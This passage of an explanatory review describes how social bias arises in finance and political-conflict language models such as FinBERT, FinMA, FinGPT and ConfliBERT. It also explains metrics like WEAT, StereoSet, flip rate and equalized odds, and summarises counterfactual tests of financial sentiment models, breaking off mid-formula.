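# Bias in language models specialised for finance and social science, and how attempts to reduce it are evaluated

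## Language models built for finance and social science, and what counts as bias in them

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to words in context, which allows it to complete, classify or write text. Developers train general-purpose models on books, web pages and other text on almost every subject. They train domain-specific models partly or entirely on text from one field, such as finance or political conflict. Financial firms and researchers use these models to score the tone of news and to answer questions about company reports. Political scientists use them to turn news articles into data on wars, protests and terrorist attacks.

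Language models built for finance and social science can treat social groups unequally. A sentiment classifier may change its label for a sentence when "he" becomes "she", and a system that screens loan applications may reject creditworthy applicants from one group more often than from another. Researchers call both of these bias, and they call any change intended to reduce it debiasing. The change may be to the training data, the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), its activations (the values it computes while processing a text), its instructions or its outputs. Because "bias" covers several different quantities, a method can reduce one without changing the others. Interpreting a claim that a method works therefore requires knowing which model was tested and which quantity was measured.

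### Three stages of training

Pre-training comes first and uses by far the most text. The developers take unlabelled text, hide part of it and adjust the weights until the model predicts the hidden part well. BERT, which Google researchers published in 2018, fills gaps. Its training masks a random 15% of the tokens (words or fragments of words), as Araci (2019), in *FinBERT*, explains, and the model predicts each one from the text on both sides. Given "The company's ___ fell short of analysts' forecasts", a well-trained model of this type assigns a high probability to "earnings". Models of the GPT and LLaMA families predict the next word from the preceding words alone, so after "The central bank raised interest" they favour "rates". *FinRobot* (2024), which describes a platform for financial AI agents, gives the quantity that next-word training minimises:

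$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1}; \theta)$$

Here $w_t$ is the token at position $t$ in a text of $T$ tokens, and $\theta$ is the model's weights. The sum shrinks as the model gives a higher probability to the token that came next.

Continued pre-training trains an existing model further on unlabelled text from one field. A developer might, for example, train BERT to predict missing words in several years of Reuters market reports. The case for this extra step is that financial language works differently from everyday language. In *When FLUE Meets FLANG*, Shah, Chawla and colleagues (2022) point out that a rise in crude oil prices is bad news for financial markets, although a sentence reporting it may contain no words that usually signal bad news.

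Fine-tuning trains the model on examples of the task it will perform, each paired with its answer. For example, the sentence "Operating profit doubled" might be labelled "positive". For a classifier such as BERT, developers add an output layer that produces one score per label. A generative model is given the task as a written instruction and answers in text, and developers can train it with the same next-word loss.

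### The models that recur in the research

FinBERT went through all three stages. Araci started from BERT, which had been trained on more than 3.5 billion words of general text from books and English Wikipedia. Continued pre-training added 46,143 Reuters documents with a little over 29 million words, less than 1% of the original amount. Araci then fine-tuned the model on the Financial PhraseBank, which contains 4,845 sentences from financial news. Sixteen people with a background in finance or business had labelled these as positive, negative or neutral, according to the likely effect on the company's share price. FinBERT assigns one of these labels to a new sentence. It was right 86% of the time, against 85% for a version trained without the Reuters text, so the financial pre-training improved accuracy very little. Araci suspected that this dataset left little room for improvement.

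*FinBERT* (2020) introduced a different model with the same name as Araci's, a version of BERT with its own pre-training on financial communications. *Towards a more efficient bias detection in financial language models* (Hadj Kacem, Khanfir and Papadakis, 2026) compared bias in five financial models, including Araci's FinBERT rather than the 2020 model.

FinMA is a generative model that follows written instructions. In *PIXIU*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) made it by fine-tuning versions of LLaMA, Meta's general-purpose model, with 7 and 30 billion parameters, without continued pre-training on unlabelled financial text. They took 136,609 examples from nine existing datasets of news, tweets, financial agreements, earnings reports and share prices, and added instructions written by domain experts. One of the nine is the Financial PhraseBank, so labels from the same sixteen annotators helped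 shape both FinMA and FinBERT. FinMA's uses include sentiment labelling, headline classification, question answering and forecasting share-price movements, but it does well on only some tasks. The 30-billion-parameter version reached 87% accuracy on the PhraseBank, against 76% for GPT-4, but correctly answered only 11% of a set of numerical questions about earnings reports, against 63% for GPT-4. Hadj Kacem and colleagues describe the FinMA they tested as a LLaMA 2 model, whereas Xie and colleagues report using the original LLaMA.

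FinGPT is an open-source framework for building financial language models, and several models share its name. Yang, Liu and Wang (2023), in *FinGPT*, proposed continuously gathering financial news, social media posts and company filings and using them to adapt existing open models for under $300 per training run. Low-rank adaptation keeps the cost low. It is a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small number of added ones, in this case 3.67 million instead of 6.17 billion. A companion paper, also called *FinGPT* (2023), lists 19 news sources, 8 social media sources, 3 sources of filings and 4 academic datasets. The framework's intended uses include automated investment advice and trading.

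Yang and colleagues labelled each news item in this framework positive, negative or neutral according to the percentage change in the share price. A positive label in FinGPT's training data therefore means that the price rose, while in FinBERT's it means that an annotator thought the price might rise. Hadj Kacem and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 release of FinGPT, and their results apply to that release.

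Wu, İrsoy and colleagues (2023) trained BloombergGPT, a 50-billion-parameter model, from scratch on 363 billion tokens of financial text and 345 billion tokens from general collections. Of the financial tokens, 298 billion come from websites that Bloomberg picked for their financial content, 38 billion from news, 14 billion from company filings, 9 billion from press releases and 5 billion from Bloomberg's own writing. Bloomberg wanted one model that could do sentiment analysis, question answering and similar work on financial documents and still perform well on general tasks. It did not release the model or the data, so outside researchers cannot run their own bias tests on the model.

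ConfliBERT is the main domain-specific model for political conflict. In *ConfliBERT*, Brandt, Alsarra and colleagues (2024) describe a BERT model pre-trained on 33.7 gigabytes of English text about politics, conflict and violence. About 2.3 gigabytes comes from expert sources such as the United Nations, think tanks and government agencies, and most of the rest is news. Some versions start from BERT's weights and others from scratch. After fine-tuning, the model can pick out articles about political violence, classify the event (armed assault or bombing, for instance) and find the names of the people, organisations and places involved. Researchers combine these outputs into datasets of who did what to whom. Brandt and colleagues found it more accurate at such tasks than three open general-purpose models of 2024, Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, and hundreds of times faster, which matters for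 projects that process millions of articles.

Much of the research on reducing bias tests general-purpose models on financial or political tasks rather than testing any of these five specialised models. Results for general-purpose models may not hold for specialised ones, or vice versa.

### Error, social bias and harm

In statistics, bias is a systematic gap between an estimate and the true value. A classifier that overstates the number of bombings by 10% every year is biased in this sense, regardless of who carried them out. Many of a model's mistakes are unrelated to social groups. FinBERT labelled as negative a report that a company's pre-tax loss had shrunk from 2.2 million euros to 0.3 million, which Araci attributes to the model having failed to identify the larger figure.

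*Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models* (Gallegos, Rossi and colleagues, 2023) defines social bias as unequal treatment or outcomes between social groups that arise from historical and structural differences in power. Members of such a group share a protected attribute, a characteristic such as race, sex or age on which unequal treatment is legally or morally suspect. Error and social bias overlap when a model makes more mistakes about one group than about another. Social bias can also occur without error. A model could predict loan defaults perfectly and still reproduce an injustice if past discrimination had left one group with less money to repay.

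Measurement alone does not settle whether a difference is unjust, because that is a moral question. In *Language (Technology) is Power*, Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020) read 146 papers on bias in language technology and found that many never stated whom the behaviour in question harms or why it is wrong. They sorted the papers by kind of harm. Allocative harm (they write "allocational") occurs when a system unfairly distributes resources such as credit, or opportunities such as jobs, between groups. Representational harm occurs when a system portrays a group less favourably than others, demeans it or fails to recognise that it exists.

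A refused mortgage is an allocative harm, whereas a lower sentiment score for a sentence because it mentions a woman is at most a representational harm until someone bases a decision on it. Researchers have often assumed a link between the two. Thirty of the 146 papers gave allocative harm as a reason for their work, but only four proposed a technique for measuring or reducing it. The literature has grown a great deal since 2020, but the distinction is still relevant in finance, where the usual concern is who gets the money.

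### Bias inside the model

Researchers also distinguish bias by where they find it. Anoop K, Gangan and colleagues (2022), in *Towards an Enhanced Understanding of Bias in Pre-trained Neural Language Models*, call it intrinsic when it arises in pre-training and extrinsic when it arises in the later task. Intrinsic bias is measured as unequal associations with social groups in the model itself, for example if BERT represents "engineer" as closer to "man" than to "woman". Extrinsic bias is measured as unequal predictions, errors or decisions when the model performs a task, for example if FinBERT relabels an earnings report when the chief executive's pronoun changes. Gallegos and colleagues report that several studies have found only a weak or inconsistent link between the two.

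The best-known intrinsic measure is the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT). It works on embeddings, the lists of numbers by which a model represents words, and uses the cosine of the angle between two embeddings as a measure of how closely the words are related. An example in *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* (2018) compares mathematical words $S$ ("algebra", "geometry") and artistic words $T$ ("poetry", "symphony") with male words $M$ and female words $F$. Each mathematical or artistic word $w$ gets a score for how much closer it lies to the male words:

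$$s(w) = \text{mean}_{m \in M} \cos(w, m) - \text{mean}_{f \in F} \cos(w, f)$$

The bias score is the difference between the two subjects, divided by the standard deviation of $s$ over all their words:

$$d = \frac{\text{mean}_{w \in S}\, s(w) - \text{mean}_{w \in T}\, s(w)}{\text{sd}_{w \in S \cup T}\, s(w)}$$

A positive $d$ means that mathematics is associated more with male words and the arts more with female words. A score near zero is harder to interpret. As *Semantic Properties of cosine based bias scores for word embeddings* (2024) notes, the test can confirm a particular stereotype but cannot prove that a model has none. The Sentence Encoder Association Test (SEAT) applies the same formula to whole sentences by putting the words into bland templates such as "This is ___" and comparing the embeddings of the resulting sentences.

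Sentence-pair tests use the probabilities a model assigns to words. CrowS-Pairs contains pairs such as "My mom spent all day cooking for Thanksgiving" and the same sentence with "dad". The test masks the shared words one at a time, takes the model's probability for each one given the rest of the sentence, and adds up the logarithms. The score is the percentage of pairs in which the more stereotypical sentence has the higher total, and 50% indicates no overall preference.

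StereoSet adds a meaningless option to the stereotypical and anti-stereotypical ones, so as to catch models that look unbiased only because they are bad at language. It records how often the model prefers a meaningful option to the meaningless one ($lms$, in per cent) and how often it prefers the stereotype to the anti-stereotype ($ss$), and combines them:

$$iCAT = lms \cdot \frac{\min(ss,\ 100 - ss)}{50}$$

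A model with $lms = 90$ and $ss = 60$ scores 72. A model that always chooses at random has a perfectly balanced $ss$ of 50, but its $lms$ is also 50, so it scores 50. The ideal score is 100. None of these four tests involves making a decision about a borrower or labelling a news report.

### Bias in labels and decisions

The extrinsic measure closest to the sentence-pair tests is the flip rate. It needs counterfactual pairs, which are two inputs meant to differ only in a cue to group membership. Hadj Kacem and colleagues produced theirs by substitution in real financial sentences, turning a statement that "the CEO said he was confident" into one with "she". For $N$ pairs $(x_i, x_i')$ and a model that gives the label $\hat{y}(x)$,

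$$\text{flip rate} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[\hat{y}(x_i) \neq \hat{y}(x_i')\right]$$

The bracket equals 1 when the labels differ and 0 when they agree. The measure is based on the idea that similar cases should be treated alike, a version of what Gallegos and colleagues call individual fairness. It is easy to apply because it doesn't require knowing the correct label.

The rate has two weaknesses. It ignores the direction of changes. If ten of a hundred loan decisions flip, all ten may have gone against women, or five may have gone against them and five in their favour. It also depends on the quality of the pairs. Hadj Kacem and colleagues used a substitution list that pairs "CEO" with "Assistant" as gendered terms, but a sentence about an assistant's confidence in the company may well deserve a different label from one about the chief executive's.

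Measures of group fairness compare totals. Let $\hat{Y} = 1$ mean that the lender approves an application, let $Y = 1$ mean that the applicant would repay, and let $G$ be the applicant's group. The demographic parity difference, also called the statistical parity difference, is the gap in approval rates:

$$P(\hat{Y} = 1 \mid G = A) - P(\hat{Y} = 1 \mid G = B)$$

A value of zero reflects the view that groups should receive a benefit at the same rate, whatever their other differences. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, raise two objections to this standard. A lender can meet it by choosing borrowers carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as it approves the same percentage of each. And if the groups repay at different rates, a lender that predicted repayment perfectly and approved only those who would repay would fail it.

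They proposed equalized odds instead:

$$P(\hat{Y} = 1 \mid G = A,\ Y = y) = P(\hat{Y} = 1 \mid G = B,\ Y = y), \quad y \in \{0, 1\}$$

For $y = 1$ this requires equal true positive rates, so people who would repay are equally likely to get a loan in both groups. For $y = 0$ it requires equal false positive rates among those who would default. The idea is that people who would behave alike should have the same chances. Hardt and colleagues also propose a weaker condition, equal opportunity, which keeps only the requirement for people who would repay.

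### A worked example

Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply to the same lender.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 80 | 60 |
| Approved, of those who would repay | 76 (95%) | 57 (95%) |
| Would not repay | 20 | 40 |
| Approved, of those who would not repay | 4 (20%) | 8 (20%) |
| Approved in total | 80 (80%) | 65 (65%) |

Equalized odds holds exactly, since the true positive rate is 95% and the false positive rate 20% in both groups. Demographic parity fails by 15 percentage points. The gap follows from simple arithmetic. If a share $r$ of a group would repay, and the true and false positive rates are $t$ and $f$, the lender approves a share $rt + (1 - r)f$ of that group. With $t$ and $f$ the same for everyone, the difference between the groups is

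$$(r_A - r_B)(t - f) = (0.80 - 0.60)(0.95 - 0.20) = 0.15$$

It disappears only if the groups repay equally often or if $t = f$, in which case the lender's decisions are unrelated to repayment.

Closing the gap would break equalized odds. To raise group B's approval rate to 80%, the lender would have to approve 15 more people, but it has refused only three who would repay. At least 12 of the new loans would go to people who default, raising group B's false positive rate from 20% to at least 50%. Lowering group A's rate to 65% instead would mean refusing at least 11 people who would have repaid.

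An advocate of demographic parity can answer that equalized odds accepts the repayment figures as given. If group B repays less often because earlier discrimination left its members poorer, then equal error rates pass that disadvantage on to the next round of loans. The choice between the two measures depends on whether the lender should be held responsible for differences that existed before anyone applied. Equalized odds is also difficult to apply in practice because it requires knowing who would have repaid, and a lender does not normally find that out about the people it refuses.

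The flip rate cannot be calculated from the table. Someone would have to change the cue that signals group membership in each of the 200 applications and run them again. The flip rate could be zero despite the 15-point gap if the system responded only to income and savings and these differed between the groups. Hardt and colleagues make the related point that hiding the protected attribute from a model often leaves other features that predict it, so decisions can follow group lines without any mention of the group.

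## How bias enters a model through its text, its labels and its starting weights

A language model for finance or political science can acquire social bias from its training text, the general-purpose model its developers start with, and the labels they use for fine-tuning. Anyone who wants to reduce the bias needs to know where it came from. Filtering company filings achieves little if the bias came from BERT's weights. If the labels record unfair decisions, a better base model won't help much either.

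### From word counts to probabilities

Pre-training rewards a model for matching the frequencies in its text. Suppose a collection of news contains 100 sentences of the form "The chief financial officer said ___ expected higher sales", with "he" in 80 of them and "she" in 20. If the model gives "he" the probability $p$ and "she" the probability $1-p$, its total loss on these sentences is

$$L(p) = -80 \log p - 20 \log (1-p)$$

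The derivative, $-80/p + 20/(1-p)$, is zero at $p = 0.8$, so the loss is lowest, at 50.0, when the model reproduces the 80:20 split. An even-handed model with $p = 0.5$ would have a loss of 69.3, and training would push $p$ towards 0.8.

Real models use the same weights for similar contexts instead of keeping a separate count for every sentence, so what a model learns about finance chiefs can carry over to treasurers and bankers. How people use the model can also widen the gap. A program that always picks the most likely word would write "he" in all 100 sentences.

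BERT assigns a probability to every word in its vocabulary, so researchers test it for gender bias by adding up the probabilities of gendered words. *Selection Bias Induced Spurious Correlations in Large Language Models* (2022) does this for the five words the model ranks highest. *UnMASKed* (2024) applies a related test to prompts about jobs. BERT strongly favoured male words in prompts about finance, with an effect size of 0.99, and favoured female words in prompts about fashion, with an effect size of 0.16.

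In *How Far Can Bias Go?*, Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024) traced gender bias from training text to output in OLMo, a general-purpose model with published training data. For each of 220 occupations, they sampled 100,000 documents and counted the gendered words in sentences that mention the occupation. Only 28 occupations appeared more often with female words than with male ones. They then had the model continue neutral openings that named an occupation, such as "On a typical day, the ...". The proportion of women in its output followed the proportion in the training text but was slightly lower. This happened even when the model drew words at random according to their probabilities, so always picking the most likely word cannot fully explain the result.

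Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting History*, changed a model's training text to test whether the text causes bias or only correlates with it. They took partly trained versions of OLMo 2, a later general-purpose model, and found professions for which it showed gender bias. In the next portion of training text, they swapped the pronouns in every document that mentioned those professions, then repeated that portion of the training. They measured bias by asking the model which person the pronoun refers to in sentences such as "The developer argued with the designer because she did not like the design". Before the swap, OLMo 2 answered more accurately when the pronoun fitted the stereotype. The swap narrowed this gap in models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, for both male- and female-stereotyped jobs.

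The experiment covered only a short period early in training, and Nadkarni and colleagues do not claim that pronouns are the only cause. But *Pythia* (2023) reports that the same kind of swap reduced bias in another family of general-purpose models, without a major loss of language ability. Together, these results are fairly strong evidence that unequal text causes unequal probabilities, at least for gender and occupation.

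### What company filings contain

Specialised text is often more polite than web text. In finance, the best evidence on whether it is also less biased comes from *BeanCounter* (Wang and Levy, 2024), a dataset of 159 billion tokens from the documents that companies file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, including annual reports, quarterly reports and their attachments. Banks and other financial firms contribute the most text.

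Wang and Levy counted the filings that contain at least one pronoun of each kind, so a filing with one "he" counts the same as a filing with a hundred. They report 48.5% for "he" forms and 29.8% for "she" forms. Their text describes these as percentages of all filings, but their table caption describes them as percentages of the 68.2% of filings that contain any gender pronoun. The caption must be right, because the table also includes "they" as a gender pronoun, at 93.8%, and a pronoun in that list can't appear in more than 68.2% of all filings. About 33% of all filings therefore contain a "he" form, and about 20% contain a "she" form.

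Wang and Levy also searched for words that describe demographic groups.

| Type of descriptor | Share of all filings | Common terms, as a share of those filings |
|---|---|---|
| Nationality | 79.3% | American 91.6%, Chinese 11.3% |
| Race and ethnicity | 50.0% | European 81.2%, Latin 18.9%, Asian 18.7% |
| Gender and sex | 9.8% | feminine 67.7%, masculine 67.5%, female 25.0% |
| Religion | 9.5% | religious 30.2%, Christian 29.4% |
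| Sexual orientation | 0.3% | LGBTQ 55.7%, gay 32.7% |

Many of these mentions probably have little to do with people. "European" can describe a market or a subsidiary. "Feminine" and "masculine" appear at almost the same rate, most likely because contracts often state that words in the masculine include the feminine. Wang and Levy left out "Black" and "white" because filings mostly use these words in other senses, so the table misses some references to race.

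They used Perspective, a Google tool that rates how toxic a comment is, to score the sentences in the filings that contain a group descriptor. They compared these scores with those of sentences from C4, a large collection of web pages, matched so that each descriptor appeared equally often in both sets. For the most common descriptors, the average score was 59% to 90% lower in the filings. The few toxic sentences in the filings tended to concern animal breeding, illnesses or examples of conduct that a company's ethics policy forbids. Toxic sentences in C4 were more often attacks on a group.

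### Less toxic output, but not for every group

Wang and Levy then continued pre-training two small general-purpose models, Pythia-1.4B and Phi-1.5, on 1 billion tokens of BeanCounter. They gave each model prompts that tend to elicit toxic text and counted the responses that Perspective scored at 0.5 or higher.

| | Share of toxic responses | Average Perspective score |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B, before | 5.79% | 0.130 |
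| Pythia-1.4B, after | 3.85% | 0.112 |
| Phi-1.5, before | 2.24% | 0.090 |
| Phi-1.5, after | 1.84% | 0.089 |

The share of toxic responses fell by 33% for Pythia and 18% for Phi. But the average score fell by only 14% and 2%, so Phi's typical response hardly changed.

A second test gave each model a safety score for each of 13 groups. The score is higher when the model is less likely to produce toxic statements about the group than harmless ones. Pythia's scores rose by 6% to 21%. Phi's rose by 3% to 7% for most groups, but did not rise for Jewish people, Latinos, Mexicans or people with physical disabilities. Wang and Levy trained each model only once because of cost, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

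None of these tests shows whether the models became less likely to associate men with senior jobs. Such an association is a pattern across many passages, whereas toxicity is a property of a single one. Suppose a filing says "Ms. Lee is executive assistant to Mr. Brown, who has served as chief financial officer since 2015". The sentence is accurate and polite, so a toxicity filter would keep it. If thousands of filings contain similar sentences and few reverse the genders, the model will learn to expect a man in the senior post, because the loss function depends on how often words occur together and not on whether the text is polite.

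An older example is OntoNotes, a collection of text used to train systems that work out whom a pronoun refers to. *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution* (2018) reports that more than 80% of the people and other entities referred to with gendered pronouns in OntoNotes are male, and that references to men are more than twice as likely as references to women to include a job title. Text can have either imbalance without containing offensive language. Wang and Levy warn that models trained on BeanCounter may produce "he" more often than "she", although they did not test this.

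### Bias inherited from the base model

Most specialised models start from a public model such as BERT, and so begin with whatever associations it already has. Jentzsch and Turan (2023), in *Gender Bias in BERT*, tried to separate the base model's bias from the bias that fine-tuning adds. They classified film reviews as positive or negative, which is close to what FinBERT does with financial news, but they tested only general-purpose models.

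They fine-tuned seven base models on 25,000 reviews under three conditions. The reviews were either left unchanged, stripped of gendered words, or included in both a male and a female version, a form of counterfactual data augmentation. Repeating this with three lists of gendered words, containing 5, 17 and 341 pairs, gave 63 classifiers.

To measure bias, they turned each test review into an all-male and an all-female version and compared the scores, which run from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive):

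$$\text{bias} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \left[\text{score}(\text{male version}_i) - \text{score}(\text{female version}_i)\right]$$

Fifty-seven of the 63 classifiers showed a statistically significant difference. Of these, 41 scored the male versions higher and 16 the female ones. Deleting the gendered words from the training reviews did not significantly change the bias overall, and balancing them had no consistent effect. The choice of base model had a clear effect. Classifiers built on DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, had about half the bias of those built on BERT or RoBERTa, while those built on ALBERT had about twice as much. Within each family, larger models were more biased. Jentzsch and Turan conclude that the bias came mainly from the base models.

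Even in the most biased classifier, scores for the two versions of a review differed by an average of only 0.017 on the 0-to-1 scale. For BERT with the pronoun list, the average difference was 0.0025. Jentzsch and Turan acknowledge that with so many test reviews, even tiny differences become statistically significant. Their method could also miss some of the bias that fine-tuning adds, because deleting words like "she" and "actress" leaves names and plots in place. They describe the seven base models as trained on similar text, so the differences between the models probably come more from size and design than from training text.

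Fine-tuning can change a model's associations in other settings. *Fine-Tuned LLMs are "Time Capsules" for Tracking Societal Bias Through Books* (2025) compares general-purpose models before and after fine-tuning on books. Llama 3 70B referred to Islam and Christianity less often afterwards, whereas Gemini referred to both more often. A developer therefore cannot predict how new text will affect a model by looking at the text alone.

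Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, show that further training can make a model write about women more often without removing its stereotypes about occupations. They studied the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 as a base model and after each of three successive training stages: fine-tuning on instructions, training on human or machine preferences, and training on tasks with checkable answers. Each version wrote short life stories about workers in 15 occupations without being told the workers' gender. Compared with the base model, the odds that the worker would be a woman were 2.3 times as high after the first stage, 2.8 times after the second and 3.1 times after the third. But the differences between occupations persisted, and the jobs that the base model associated with men still had a larger share of male workers than the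 others.

Word counts do not explain the shift. The instruction data contained only 7.7% more female words than male ones, and it mentioned most of the 15 occupations mainly in connection with men. The idea that a model copies the proportions in its training text works reasonably well for pre-training, but it does not predict the effects of later stages.

### Continuing from BERT or starting from scratch

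A developer who distrusts BERT's associations could train a new model on financial text alone. This would avoid the associations BERT learned from Wikipedia and novels, but the new model would still learn whatever associations the financial text contains.

The 2020 FinBERT comes in two versions, one for each approach. Both were trained on company reports, earnings calls and analyst reports, but one started from BERT's weights and kept its vocabulary, while the other started from scratch with its own vocabulary. Peng, Chersoni and colleagues (2021), in *Is Domain Adaptation Worth Your Investment?*, compared both with the original BERT on seven financial tests, including sentiment analysis and the interpretation of numbers. The version that started from BERT's weights did best on most of them. It beat BERT by an average of 0.85 points out of 100 on F1, an accuracy measure, excluding one dataset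 on which BERT came first. The version trained from scratch performed about as well as BERT.

These gaps are sometimes small compared with the variation between runs, and Peng and colleagues measured accuracy rather than bias. Still, their result gives developers a practical reason to continue from a general-purpose model, because it is cheaper and at least as accurate. But developers who do this also start with that model's weights. Araci's FinBERT read so little financial text, compared with what BERT had already read, that the associations BERT had learned could easily have survived.

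### Few direct comparisons

To find out how domain training affects social bias, researchers can test a base model, train it further on text from one field, and test it again. Very few studies have done this for finance. Wang and Levy did so for toxicity. Hadj Kacem and colleagues instead compared their financial models with one another to see whether the same inputs reveal bias in several of them.

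The broadest evidence comes from other fields. In *A Predictive Factor Analysis of Social Biases and Task-Performance*, Zhou, Camacho-Collados and Bollegala (2023) tested 39 public models that predict missing words, some general-purpose and others specialised in social media, law or biomedicine. They measured how often each model preferred the stereotype in CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet, where 50% is neutral.

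| | CrowS-Pairs | StereoSet |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models | 54.2% | 56.1% |
| Domain-specific models | 54.0% | 57.0% |
| Social media models only | 53.3% | 57.4% |
| Multilingual models | 50.3% | 52.1% |

Domain-specific models were slightly less biased on one test and slightly more biased on the other, and Zhou and colleagues conclude that specialisation made no clear difference. In their statistical analysis, the best predictors of a language model's bias score were its size, its training objective and the way it splits words into tokens. That analysis covered only general-purpose English models, so it does not show how much the training domain matters compared with these features.

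The averages are also limited because Zhou and colleagues compared existing models, which differ in many ways at once, and trained none themselves. If legal text reduced bias and social media text increased it, the two effects could cancel out in an average. Sentence-pair tests also may not predict how a model will behave in use. *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* (2025) found few differences between groups when general-purpose models answered knowledge questions, but clearer differences when the models gave salary advice.

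For *AfriStereo*, Le Beux, Audu and colleagues (2025) asked 107 volunteers in Senegal, Kenya and Nigeria about common stereotypes and turned the answers into sentence pairs such as "Women are caring" and "Women are uncaring". Nine general-purpose models preferred the stereotype in 63% to 78% of pairs. Araci's FinBERT, a financial model, preferred it in 50%, which Le Beux and colleagues take as a sign that specialised training may weaken stereotypes.

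This is weak evidence. BERT was not tested, so there is no way to tell whether FinBERT's financial training lowered the score or whether BERT would have scored the same. A score of 50% can also come from guessing, and FinBERT's last stage of training, on sentiment labels, may have damaged its ability to predict missing words.

In political science, bias can concern armies and rebels as well as demographic groups. *Are LLMs Ready for Conflict Monitoring?* (2026) warns that models that treat state forces as more legitimate than their opponents could lead to under-reporting of state violence.

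### When the label is the problem

Fine-tuning uses the same kind of loss as pre-training, but the model now predicts a label. If loan officers approved 80% of a certain kind of application, the model minimises its loss by giving such applications an 80% chance of approval, whether or not the officers' decisions were right.

Labels reflect the annotators' judgement. If the people who labelled the Financial PhraseBank shared a prejudice about, say, young chief executives, their labels would contain it, and FinBERT and FinMA could learn it.

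A majority vote does not solve this, and can make it worse. Suppose each annotator has a 50% chance of labelling an ambiguous statement negative when the speaker is a man, and a 60% chance when the speaker is a woman. If five annotators vote independently, the majority label will be negative 50% of the time for men and 68% of the time for women. The vote removes individual mistakes but widens the shared 10-point difference to 18 points. Keeping only the sentences on which annotators agree, as Peng and colleagues did when they used 2,264 of the PhraseBank sentences, has a similar weakness, since annotators may agree because they share a prejudice.

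Jentzsch and Turan's experiment offers some indirect evidence on how much labels matter. Its labels came from reviewers' star ratings. If reviewers had given lower ratings to films about women, a classifier could have learned to treat female words as a sign of a low rating, and deleting those words from the training data should have reduced the bias. It did not do so consistently, which suggests that the labels contributed little in that case. However, a label that records a decision about a person, such as whether they got a loan, leaves more scope for prejudice than a film rating does.

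Suppose that 100 people in each of two groups would repay a loan, and that loan officers approved 90 of them in group A and 70 in group B. A model trained on these decisions could learn to copy them exactly, using the applicant's group or details associated with it, such as address. If its developers tested it against other past decisions by the same officers, it would appear perfect, and it would satisfy equalized odds with past approval as the correct answer. Measured against actual repayment, its true positive rates would be 90% for group A and 70% for group B. The test would miss this bias because its labels contain the same bias as the training data.

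Using repayment as the label avoids copying the officers' decisions, but lenders observe repayment only for people who received a loan. If the officers accepted only the safest applicants from group B, the group's repayment record will look better than if they had treated everyone alike. The model would also see few ordinary applicants from that group, so its predictions for them could be wrong in either direction.

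Police records raise a similar problem because they depend on where officers look. If 10% of people in each of two districts commit an offence, but police detect 40% of offences in one district and 20% in the other, the records will show rates of 4% and 2%. A model trained to predict recorded offences will rate people in the first district as twice as risky, although they offend at the same rate. Conflict datasets built from news reports can be skewed in the same way, since attacks in places journalists rarely visit are less likely to enter the data.

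## Tests of financial models on news sentiment, stock preference and credit risk

Researchers have tested financial language models for unequal treatment in sentiment labels, forecasts of market risk, stock preferences and credit decisions. The models' outputs often change when a company's name or a cue to group membership changes. Few tests include the controls needed to show that the name or cue itself caused the change, and the credit tests rely heavily on one small, old dataset from Germany.

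### Swapping group terms in financial news

Hadj Kacem and colleagues tested how often sentiment labels change when the group terms in a text change. They took 16,969 passages of 42 to 186 words from US financial news and company statements. A program called HInter then replaced group terms listed in a dictionary, producing 125,161 pairs of original and altered texts. The dictionary covers gender ("businessman" becomes "businesswoman"), race and nationality ("Black" becomes "White", "American" becomes "Chinese"), and a category called body, in which "man" can become "autistic man". Some pairs differ in one attribute and others in two, as when "He leads the American firm to success" becomes "She leads the Asian firm to success".

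Five models then labelled both versions positive, negative or neutral. Three are classifiers: Araci's FinBERT, and versions of the general-purpose models DeBERTa-v3 and DistilRoBERTa that a developer had fine-tuned on financial news. The other two, FinMA and FinGPT, generate text, so Hadj Kacem and colleagues gave them a written instruction and allowed only answers that began with one of the three labels. They always took the most probable answer, so random sampling cannot explain any change in label. They counted every such change as bias.

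| Model | Flip rate, one attribute changed | Flip rate, two changed | Body only | Gender only | Race only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FinBERT | 0.58% | 0.75% | 1.89% | 0.69% | 0.25% |
| DeBERTa-v3 | 0.60% | 0.75% | 1.69% | 0.70% | 0.30% |
| DistilRoBERTa | 0.60% | 0.75% | 1.69% | 0.70% | 0.30% |
| FinMA | 3.99% | 3.23% | 9.23% | 2.77% | 3.25% |
| FinGPT | 6.05% | 5.97% | 5.39% | 6.10% | 6.13% |

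Changing two attributes did not reliably flip more labels than changing one, and in FinMA it flipped fewer. But about 30% of the two-attribute flips in FinGPT and the three classifiers, and 4% in FinMA, did not appear with any single change, so a test that changes only one attribute at a time would miss them.

The rows for DeBERTa-v3 and DistilRoBERTa are identical, and Hadj Kacem and colleagues report that the same pairs flipped in both. This is very unlikely to be a coincidence, because the two models differ in size and design. A mistake such as running one model twice under two names would explain it, in which case the study covers four models rather than five. The pair counts also contain an error. The paper gives 22,972 pairs for body, 105,962 for gender and 121,490 for race, a total of 250,424. If each of the 125,161 pairs changed at most two attributes, the total could not exceed 250,322.

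Only nine pairs flipped in both FinMA and FinGPT. If the two models' flips were unrelated, we would expect roughly 240 to 300 shared flips by chance, given how often each model flips. Different things therefore seem to make the two models change their labels, which counts against the idea that both learned the same prejudice from similar text.

Hadj Kacem and colleagues also looked for a cheaper way to find flips, because running a large model on every pair is expensive. They first ran DistilRoBERTa and measured how far its three label probabilities moved between the two versions of each text. Their measure was the Jensen–Shannon distance. For probabilities $p_i$ before the swap and $q_i$ after it, with $m_i$ as their average,

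$$\text{JSD} = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i p_i \log_2 \frac{p_i}{m_i} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i q_i \log_2 \frac{q_i}{m_i}}$$

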